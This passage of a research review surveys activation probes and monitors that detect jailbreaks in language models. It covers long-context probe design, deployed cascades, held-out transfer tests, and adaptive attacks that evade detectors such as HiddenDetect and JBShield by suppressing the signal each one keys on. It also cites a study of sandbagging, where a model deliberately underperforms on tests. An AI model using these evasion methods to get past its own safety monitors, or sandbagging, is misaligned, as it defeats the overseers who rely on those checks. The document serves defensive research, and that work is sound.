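The main problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The goal was therefore a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

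A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the mean. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same attack sits in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the mean is about −1, almost the same as for the code alone. In the researchers' test, a probe of this kind missed 99% of long-context attacks.

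An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh a few important ones. The researchers' MultiMax design instead takes the highest score:

score = Σ over h of max over j of (v(h)·y(j))

Here y(j) is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each v(h) is a vector the probe learns in training. For each vector, only the token with the highest score counts, so extra code can't dilute the attack.

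Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average. An attack gets a high score only if several neighbouring tokens score high, but the amount of surrounding text doesn't affect its score. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens has a similar purpose.

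The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
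| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks, down from 99%, without any training on long prompts. The researchers achieved this by working out why their detector failed, and they didn't need to explain what an attack does inside Gemini. This partly supports the engineering view, but it also shows that understanding the detector helps, even if researchers don't understand the model.

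An automated search relied even less on understanding. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The final design performed about as well as the selected probe, and AlphaEvolve found solutions similar to MultiMax without being given them. Some of the later programs had comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because the instructions had asked for crazy suggestions.

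### Leaving the doubtful cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but theirs uses two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model.

The probe can therefore flag a prompt by itself, which it can't do in Anthropic's cascade. This saves calls to the language model when the answer seems obvious, but the upper threshold has to be very high if attacks are rare. At its single threshold, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

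In the researchers' tests, running the probe and passing about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone. This kind of cascade could also match or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

All these error rates depend on how the researchers chose the thresholds. They treated a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A company that cared more about missed attacks could catch more of them by lowering the thresholds, but it would also interrupt more users.

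That choice may explain some of the misses on automated red-teaming, where the selected probe did worst. For each attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story-like prompt containing the harmful request, and the researchers used another model to check that the response was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts, about twice as many as Flash. Each prompt came from a single attempt, and an attacker who could revise a failed prompt would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

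### Probes in current products

The three leading American AI companies have all reported using detectors that read activations. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini against cyberattack requests. Anthropic and OpenAI described their use of such detectors more recently, in September 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cascade of classifiers for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained language model then examines anything that appears related to cybersecurity. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, versions of those exchanges that imitate the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which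 the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, so a user with a legitimate question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to have fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but more than Claude Opus 5 has. It chose this wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

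The newer Claude Fable 5.2 works in a similar way from the user's side. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, but it doesn't describe how the detectors work.

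OpenAI added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse to the safeguards of GPT-5.6 and built on those safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The classifiers work alongside the model's own refusals and a separate effort to find and disrupt abuse after it happens. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

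Companies combine safeguards because one can catch attacks that another misses. If Astra's refusals let 8.5% of attacks through and a detector missed 10% of attacks, fewer than 1% would get past both, provided that the two failed independently. They might not, because a disguise that hides a harmful request from the model's refusal training might also hide it from a detector that reads the same model's activations.

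Anthropic has added a further layer called self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to rate the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because it reuses the intermediate results already stored from processing the conversation. With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. That false positive rate would be far too high for automatic blocking but is more manageable for prioritising conversations for human review, and each assessment includes a priority score for this purpose.

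False alarms hurt users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The update helped people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, among others.

Companies can also update a detector quickly after someone breaks it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

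### Harmful content or the jailbreak itself

One objection to counting these probes as evidence for adversarial neural patterns is that they aren't trained to find any. Cunningham and colleagues used data labelled by whether an exchange contains harmful content that the model should refuse. A request for a weapon would count as harmful with or without a jailbreak, and a request for a soup recipe would count as harmless even with one. Training on these labels therefore does little to teach the probe to distinguish a successful jailbreak from a plain harmful request. The cybersecurity probe in Fable 5.1 is even further from that task, since it escalates traffic by subject.

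A label based on content suits a defender, because the purpose of blocking a jailbreak is to prevent the harmful answer. A strange prompt that produces a soup recipe does no damage. The label also stays valid when attackers invent new techniques, which could make a label based on today's techniques obsolete.

This is a good argument for using the probes as safeguards, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks have a common internal signature. The probes' success shows, much as Latent Guard did, that activations contain usable information about harmful content, which is compatible with the sceptics' claim that jailbreaks have no such signature.

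A probe for weapons and cyberattacks won't stop a jailbreak that produces some other kind of harm, so developers need labelled data for each subject they want to cover. A detector that recognised the attack itself could, in principle, work for any subject.

The probes also depend on the harm remaining visible in the activations. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring during the response, so it may catch cases like the disguised word "bomb", which Claude recognised only after writing it. Kramár and colleagues probe only the prompt, where some disguises leave little sign of harm, and they list probing responses as future work.

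Not knowing what a probe has learned matters most when the probe misses an attack. Engineers can add that attack to the training data and retrain the probe, but unless they know why it failed, they can't easily tell whether they have fixed a general weakness or only covered that example. To find out, they have to test the new probe on attacks unlike any in its training data.

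## Whether detectors recognise attacks they were not trained on

A detector trained on some kinds of jailbreak should recognise new kinds if all jailbreaks leave a common trace inside the model, but should do poorly on them if each kind leaves its own trace. Ball and colleagues found that a correction built from one kind of jailbreak could reverse others, but they applied it to prompts they already knew were jailbreaks. Researchers test recognition by leaving one kind of attack out of the training data and then testing the detector on it.

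### Leaving out one method at a time

In the 2024 workshop paper *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and gave the modified prompts to Gemma 7B. A second model graded whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers then trained probes to predict success from the activation at the end of the instruction, before Gemma had written anything. Every prompt was harmful, so a probe couldn't do well just by recognising harm.

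The researchers compared a linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries. On new prompts from jailbreak methods included in training, the linear probe was right 93% of the time and the network 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then took the nine methods that worked most often and left each out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method fell to 64% for the linear probes and 59% for the networks.

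Accuracy was below 50% for some held-out attack methods. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that something associated with success in the training attacks was associated with failure in the held-out attack. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the test sets contained only 62 to 202 prompts.

Novelty probably explains only part of the fall from 93% to 64%. The most successful method worked 83% of the time on Gemma, while the median method worked 4%. A probe could predict success on familiar attacks fairly well just by recognising the method, which should be easy because the activations formed clusters by method. This would not help on a held-out method, for which the researchers used equal numbers of successes and failures. A better baseline than 93% would be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested within a single method.

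An expanded version by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) covers five open models with three to eight billion parameters. Accuracy on attack methods seen in training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. On held-out methods, it typically averaged under 70% and was often below chance. The exception was Mistral's model, where accuracy consistently transferred better. That model has had no explicit safety training, so an attack's success may depend less on how it defeats refusal.

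Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't find. The probes read only the last token, so they could miss a signal that appears over the words of the request. The main probes in the expanded version also average activations over all layers, which could hide a signal that appears only at certain layers.

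### When wording passes for harm

Probes can fail on new data even when the harmful requests are undisguised. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless prompts in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

The table shows results for two of the models on other datasets. Dolly contains harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The harmless training prompts came from a dataset called Alpaca in every case.

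| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets, correct | Dolly, correctly passed | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

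A different threshold probably wouldn't fix this. The probe in the last row flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts, so it did worse than random guessing at that threshold.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface features of the text. To check, they first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% within the same datasets, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

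In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. That rose to 83% to 100% when GPT-4o rephrased them, which suggests that the probes were reacting to the style of the instructions.

The probes also reacted to alarming words. On harmless questions containing words like "kill", such as how to kill a Python process, their false positive rate was 40% to 80%. These controls measure false alarms more directly than missed attacks. Rephrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would show how many the probe misses when the style changes.

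Probes on the first, middle and last layers all transferred poorly, and so did a small neural network. But three of the models could identify harmful requests when asked directly, classifying 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly. The relevant information was evidently available to the models, but the probes had learned an easier cue instead.

Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so it could easily learn to tell them apart by features unrelated to harm. For example, if one dataset consists mainly of questions and the other of commands, a probe can separate them by that difference alone. Prompt length can also cause errors, as Google found when its early Gemini probes missed attacks in long prompts.

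Larger and more varied training sets seem to help detectors recognise new attacks. Anthropic's probe stopped nearly all attacks by red-teamers whose attempts were not in its training data. That data did cover the subjects they asked about, so the result is evidence that the probe works against new attackers, but not that it works on new kinds of harm.

### Traces found in several models

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, are more optimistic. They studied seven transformers and a model called Mamba, which moves information between tokens without attention. For each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, X, and approximated it with 20 patterns:

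X(i, t, k) ≈ Σ aᵣ(i) bᵣ(t) cᵣ(k), summed over r = 1 to 20

Here i is the prompt, t is the token and k is the position within the activation. The number aᵣ(i) measures how strongly prompt i shows pattern r. A small classifier that used each prompt's 20 values of aᵣ(i) separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, even in early layers.

Three of the eight models were base models, which have had no refusal training, and later editing had removed the refusals of a fourth. A trace that appears in these models can't simply be a sign that a jailbreak has defeated refusal. It may come from the distinctive wording of jailbreaks, which would also explain why it appears so early in the network.

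The researchers used the trace to disrupt attacks on the edited model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their system estimates from each layer the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak, and it skips layers where the estimate exceeds 0.7. In a test, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers. Skipping only the attention part of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks, and 92 harmless prompts got normal answers.

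Kadali and Papalexakis counted garbled output as a stopped attack. This is reasonable for a defender, but garbled output doesn't show that the model regained the ability to refuse. Most of the 22 failures involved personas whose instructions recur throughout the prompt.

The detector recognised new examples of familiar kinds of attack, as the probes of Kirch and colleagues did, but the 200 prompts don't test whether it recognises new kinds. The jailbreaks among them came from the same collection as those in the training dataset, and both sets consist mainly of personas, role-play and orders to ignore safety rules. Neither includes optimised suffixes or PAIR.

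### A signal in the middle layers

Overfitting to a training set is less of a risk for a detector that needs almost no training. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next word as it reads through a prompt. They used the logit lens to get word probabilities p(v) at an intermediate layer, then calculated their entropy:

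H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is low when one word is much more likely than the rest and high when many words are about equally likely. A prompt's average entropy did not reliably show whether it was harmful, so the researchers looked at how entropy changed over the prompt. One of their scores, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is downward and the values are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75.

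Each score was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. About 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.76 in Gemma 7B.

The signal was strongest between about 50% and 85% of the network's depth, but how much it weakened by the last layer varied by model. For a related measure of trend, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.46 in Gemma but only from 0.75 to 0.74 in Qwen. Harmful prompts typically lowered entropy in Llama and Qwen but raised it in Gemma, so a defender would have to determine the direction separately for each model.

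One test used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The monotonicity score's average AUROC fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, meaning that the harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. They present it as a way to study models, not as a finished detector.

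The harmful prompts in this study were also mostly plain requests from standard test sets, and the researchers didn't check whether any of them would have succeeded. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether jailbreaks share an internal pattern. It does show that a signal can appear in several models and datasets and still depend on which harmless prompts were chosen.

### Rules built from smaller concepts

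Another approach is to detect the parts of a harmful activity and combine them. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a detector to recognise 23 concepts in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. Logical rules then define nine kinds of misuse. The rule for phishing, for example, is

creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

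The detector learns each concept from about 300 short texts. It isn't trained on complete examples of misuse, although the researchers used 50 conversations for each kind of misuse to set thresholds. A defender can therefore write a rule for a new kind of misuse without retraining, as long as the detector already covers the concepts involved. This is a different sort of transfer, because the detector identifies new attacks using concepts it has already learned.

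On Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and wrongly flagged at most 2% of closely related harmless conversations for each kind of misuse. A classifier trained on the same model's activations, using complete examples of each kind, had an average AUROC of 0.97, but it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. Separating topic from action seems to help most when legitimate and harmful requests are about the same subject.

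Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested conversations that diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter. GPT-4, reading only the text, detected 12% of those that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election interference, whereas GAVEL detected more than 85% of every kind of misuse. GAVEL's training texts were in English, but it also detected between 86% and 98% of each of the four kinds of misuse tested in Spanish and Mandarin.

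These are good results against changes in wording, but the study didn't hold out whole families of jailbreak, such as suffixes or encodings, for testing. GPT-4.1 also wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations, so they may share a style. On UltraChat, a separate collection of general conversations, GAVEL's false positive rate rose to 8.8%, perhaps partly because any of the nine rules can raise an alarm there. That rate is too high for blocking, but it might be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade. The researchers presented GAVEL at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes it as still a research project.

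### Noticing that an attack is new

A detector that can't classify a new attack might still flag it as unfamiliar. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents monitors built for this purpose. The monitors check a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm if no known attack method explains the recent ones. A switch from one known method to another shouldn't raise an alarm.

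For each known method k, the researchers set aside n example prompts and measured how far each one's activation lies from the method's average, allowing for the directions in which its prompts usually vary. They then compare a new prompt x with these examples:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of examples at least as far away as x) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 examples are at least as far away as the new prompt, p is 5/100 = 0.05. The evidence against method k is −log p, or about 3.0 here. One of the monitors, Persist-3, averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold (about 2.6 in the main experiment) for three prompts in a row.

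Suppose the averages for three known methods are 3.5, 2.8 and 1.2. The lowest is below the threshold, so the third method fits the prompts well enough and the monitor raises no alarm. If the averages were 3.5, 2.8 and 2.9 for three prompts in a row, no known method would fit and the monitor would raise an alarm.

Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four open models, holding out one method at a time. Persist-3 detected 46% of switches to the held-out method, while a monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised an alarm on any of the 1,835 streams that used a single known method, and each raised an alarm on less than 1% of streams that switched between known methods.

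Persist-3's detection rate for a held-out method depended almost entirely on that method's distance from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00). The researchers measured distance by the average evidence against the nearest known method, which is also what triggers the alarm. The correlation therefore mainly confirms that the monitor works as its mathematics predicts, and is not an independent finding about how jailbreaks work.

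The held-out methods varied in their distance from known ones: some were so similar to a known method that the monitor rarely detected them, while others were clearly different. This suggests that attack methods form groups, though prompts may also look similar because of their wording. With only eleven methods, it is hard to tell how many groups there are.

Distance should have the opposite effect on an ordinary detector, which should recognise new attacks more easily when they resemble its training data. The two kinds of detector could therefore complement each other. In a replay of attacks on Llama 2 7B, adding a monitor to either of two existing defences increased the share of successful attacks blocked by 7 to 10 percentage points. For one defence, the share rose from 39.7% to as much as 49.7%.

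The monitors work on streams of prompts, however, and can't determine whether a particular prompt is a jailbreak. The streams in these experiments also contained only attack prompts, including some plain harmful requests. In real traffic, a defender would first have to separate suspected attacks from a much larger number of harmless prompts, and errors at that stage would affect the monitors.

### Tests that separate a shared pattern from a memorised one

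High accuracy is evidence of a shared pattern only if the test rules out easier ways to get the answers right.

| Test of a detector | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|
| New prompts from familiar methods | It recognises each method |
| Harmful requests from a new dataset | It recognises harmful content, not jailbreaks |
| One held-out method | The training data contain a close relative |
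| A whole held-out family | It recognises wording common to many jailbreaks |
| A held-out family, with matched controls | Few easy explanations remain |

Holding out one attack method doesn't show that a detector recognises new kinds of attack if similar methods remain in the training data. The eleven methods that Qian and colleagues used include two that optimise suffixes, GCG and ADC, so a detector trained without GCG can still learn from ADC. A stricter test would exclude all optimised-suffix attacks from training and test the detector only on those, then do the same for role-play, encodings and the other families.

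Matched controls should include harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the wording alone. They should also include failed attempts that used the same method, because a detector of successful jailbreaks has to tell success from failure. Researchers should balance successes and failures within each method and train a text-only classifier on the same prompts. If that classifier transfers to new attacks equally well, using the activations has not improved detection.

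A new family of attacks may shift all of a detector's scores up or down without changing their order. AUROC then stays high while accuracy at the old threshold collapses, which would suggest that the new attacks share the pattern the detector learned but need a different threshold. If AUROC also falls to about 0.5, that pattern does not distinguish the new attacks from other prompts.

Finally, researchers should train another probe on the held-out family to measure how well that type of probe can do. If this probe catches 95% of the attacks and one trained only on other families catches 93% at the same false positive rate, the families share nearly all of the usable signal. If the probe trained on other families does no better than chance, each family has its own pattern, at least as far as such probes can detect. Repeating this test for every family on several models, with the controls above,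 would nearly answer the question. If probes transfer well within groups of families but not between them, there are a few patterns, and a defender needs training examples from each group.

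## Whether detectors hold against attackers who know about them

A held-out attack is new to the detector, but its designer wasn't trying to evade that detector. An adaptive attacker studies the detector and can remove whatever feature triggers it. A detector might therefore recognise every known family of jailbreak and still fail against an adaptive attacker.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) gives an example from sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A simple check of the model's text detected sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.978 against a fixed attack. When the attack was adapted to the check, the AUROC fell to 0.560, not much better than guessing, and the attack still worked.

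### Why a fixed detector is a target

Most detectors always give the same score to the same input. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that someone with a copy of the detector can therefore test attacks privately until one gets through, without the provider seeing the failures. The successful attack then works on every service that uses the same detector.

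Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if its opponents know everything about it except a secret key. Activation detectors usually have no key, so their security depends heavily on how much access the attacker has.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the detector | Evade it only by luck |
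| The method only | Build an imitation and practise on it |
| Queries | See whether the real detector flags a prompt, or even its exact score |
| A full copy | Test every attempt privately on the real detector and model |

An attacker who knows a detector's method can imitate it, which can be as useful as having a full copy. The imitation is exact if the detector is public and contains nothing secret. Most of the experiments below assume the attacker has a full copy, which is realistic for an open-weight model with a published detector but a worst case for a hosted model such as Claude or Gemini.

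### Which attacks count

An attacker has to get a harmful answer and avoid the detector in the same attempt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, therefore combine the two rates:

unflagged success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

In one test, the detector caught only 29% of attack prompts, but only 21% of the prompts jailbroke the model, so the share that succeeded unflagged was 0.21 × 0.71, or about 15%. At another setting, 64% of the prompts jailbroke the model, but the detector caught all of them, so none succeeded unflagged.

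The formula is accurate only if the detector catches successful and failed attempts equally often. If it mostly catches the failures, the true rate is higher, so counting unflagged harmful answers directly is safer.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations while the model responds. Against one adaptive attack on a Llama model, the probe stopped every attempt, but it also stopped every harmless response used for comparison. It caught every attempt in two other kinds of attack, but only 65% of variants chosen with knowledge of the probe, and 30% of those variants still succeeded. On a Mistral model, it caught none of the adaptive variants.

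### HiddenDetect and the refusal signal

HiddenDetect looks for signs that a model is leaning towards refusal. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected words that models use when they refuse or warn, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal". They built a refusal vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer ℓ, the detector uses the logit lens to turn the last token's activation into a list of word scores, s(ℓ), and compares it with the refusal vector:

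F(ℓ) = s(ℓ)·r / (‖s(ℓ)‖ ‖r‖)

To choose which layers to use, the researchers measured F on six harmful and six harmless prompts. They kept the range of layers where the gap between the two groups was larger than at the final layer. The detector adds up F over this range and flags a prompt if the total passes a threshold.

HiddenDetect averaged AUROCs of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.83 on three models that accept both images and text. No alternative in the comparison averaged more than 0.80.

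The design has a weakness because it relies on the signal that jailbreaks are meant to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that this signal was weaker in jailbreaks and peaked in later layers, but enough of it remained for the detector to work. An attacker who suppresses the rest both makes a refusal less likely and avoids the detector.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested HiddenDetect and three other detectors on two text-only models, against an attacker with a full copy of each detector. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last row of the table shows their own defence, MTK.

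| Detector | Ordinary GCG caught, Llama 2 7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 7B | Unflagged successes, Llama 2 7B | Unflagged successes, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP (region of safe activations) | 73% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF (classifier on the last layer) | 38% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 71% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

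HiddenDetect caught most suffix attacks until attackers knew about it, and then it caught almost none. SaP, which flags any activation outside a learned safe region, did no better. Even when a detector monitors many directions, an attacker can still keep activations inside the region it classifies as safe.

### Comparing a prompt with its neighbours

Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, and needs no jailbreak examples. At each layer of the model, it ranks these 1,600 references by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones.

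If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10, which average 5.5. If 30 harmful references come first and ten harmless ones follow, the average is 35.5. A harmless prompt should keep a low average throughout the network. A jailbreak contains a harmful request that the model ends up answering, so the researchers expected it to move between harmful and harmless neighbours. A second program learns the usual list of averages for harmless prompts and flags unusual lists.

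On ordinary attacks, MTK's average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. It wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 32% for HSF. That comparison favours MTK somewhat, because 200 of its harmless references came from the same collection as the test prompts. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data usually reduced their false alarms, but those detectors then caught fewer attacks.

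Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested MTK with three adaptive attacks on Llama 2, each at nine settings. At every setting, at most 19% of attempts succeeded without being flagged. MTK did much better than the other detectors, whose weakness is more firmly established than MTK's strength. One successful attack is enough to prove that a detector can be beaten, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that a detector is robust, because the attack may simply have been poor. MTK's rankings also change in jumps, so the search could target them only approximately. With a better approximation, the attacks might succeed more often.

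### JBShield's two conditions

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is meant to distinguish jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It starts with two directions. The toxic direction is the main difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the jailbreak direction is the main difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. For each direction, it uses the layer where the two groups differ most.

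The detector subtracts the average harmless activation from a new prompt's activation and measures how closely the result matches the toxic direction. It does the same with the average harmful activation and the jailbreak direction. It flags the prompt only if both similarities pass their thresholds.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.3. A plain harmful request might score 0.8 for toxicity and 0.1 for jailbreaking, so JBShield leaves it for the model to refuse. A jailbreak that scores 0.6 and 0.7 triggers the alarm. But one that scores 0.2 and 0.9 evades JBShield because its toxicity score is below the threshold. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but an attacker has to suppress only one of them.

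JBShield averaged 95% accuracy across nine attacks and five models, using just 30 examples of each attack for calibration. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.94. A second component strengthens the toxic direction and weakens the jailbreak direction when the detector finds them. It cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also ran a version of the matched control, to test whether JBShield detects jailbreaks or just their wording. They replaced the harmful content in 850 role-play jailbreaks with harmless content. JBShield correctly let through 91% to 97% of the resulting prompts on three models, but only 19% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. It seems to have relied heavily on the wording on those two models.

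The same paper includes three adaptive attacks, none of which succeeded on Llama 3 8B. The highest success rate on the other four models was 18%.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) got very different results on Llama 3 8B. Their best adaptive attack produced candidate prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4% of these candidates got a harmful answer without triggering the detector, or about 47 successes per 100 requests. Every candidate scored above the jailbreak threshold but below the toxic threshold. The detector raised no alarm because its rule requires both scores to exceed their thresholds.

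Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples still left the attack's success rate between 44% and 64%. The component that edits activations helped, but up to 38% of candidates still succeeded against it, depending on the calibration. An attack that ignored the detector succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, so JBShield worked against attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

### RTV looks for prompts that fit neither group

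Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how similar the activations are to the refusal direction at three layers, for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which they call a fingerprint.

RTV then measures how far the fingerprint f lies from the average fingerprint μ of a group of known prompts:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

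Here Σ describes how much the 15 numbers usually vary within the group and how they vary together. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the group's normal variation. RTV calculates the prompt's distance to harmless prompts and to plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both distances are above a threshold.

The calculation is easier to follow with one number instead of 15. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.1 with a spread of 0.05, and harmful ones average 0.6 with a spread of 0.1. A prompt at 0.3 is four spreads from the harmless average and three from the harmful one, so its score is the smaller distance, 3. With a threshold of 2, RTV flags it because it fits neither group. RTV lets a plain harmful request through, as JBShield would, and the model has to refuse it.

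RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. It caught all 164 prompts that had been adapted to JBShield at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. But it caught only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with JBShield's accuracies of 97% and 77%. PAIR prompts use ordinary language, and their fingerprints look much like those of harmless prompts.

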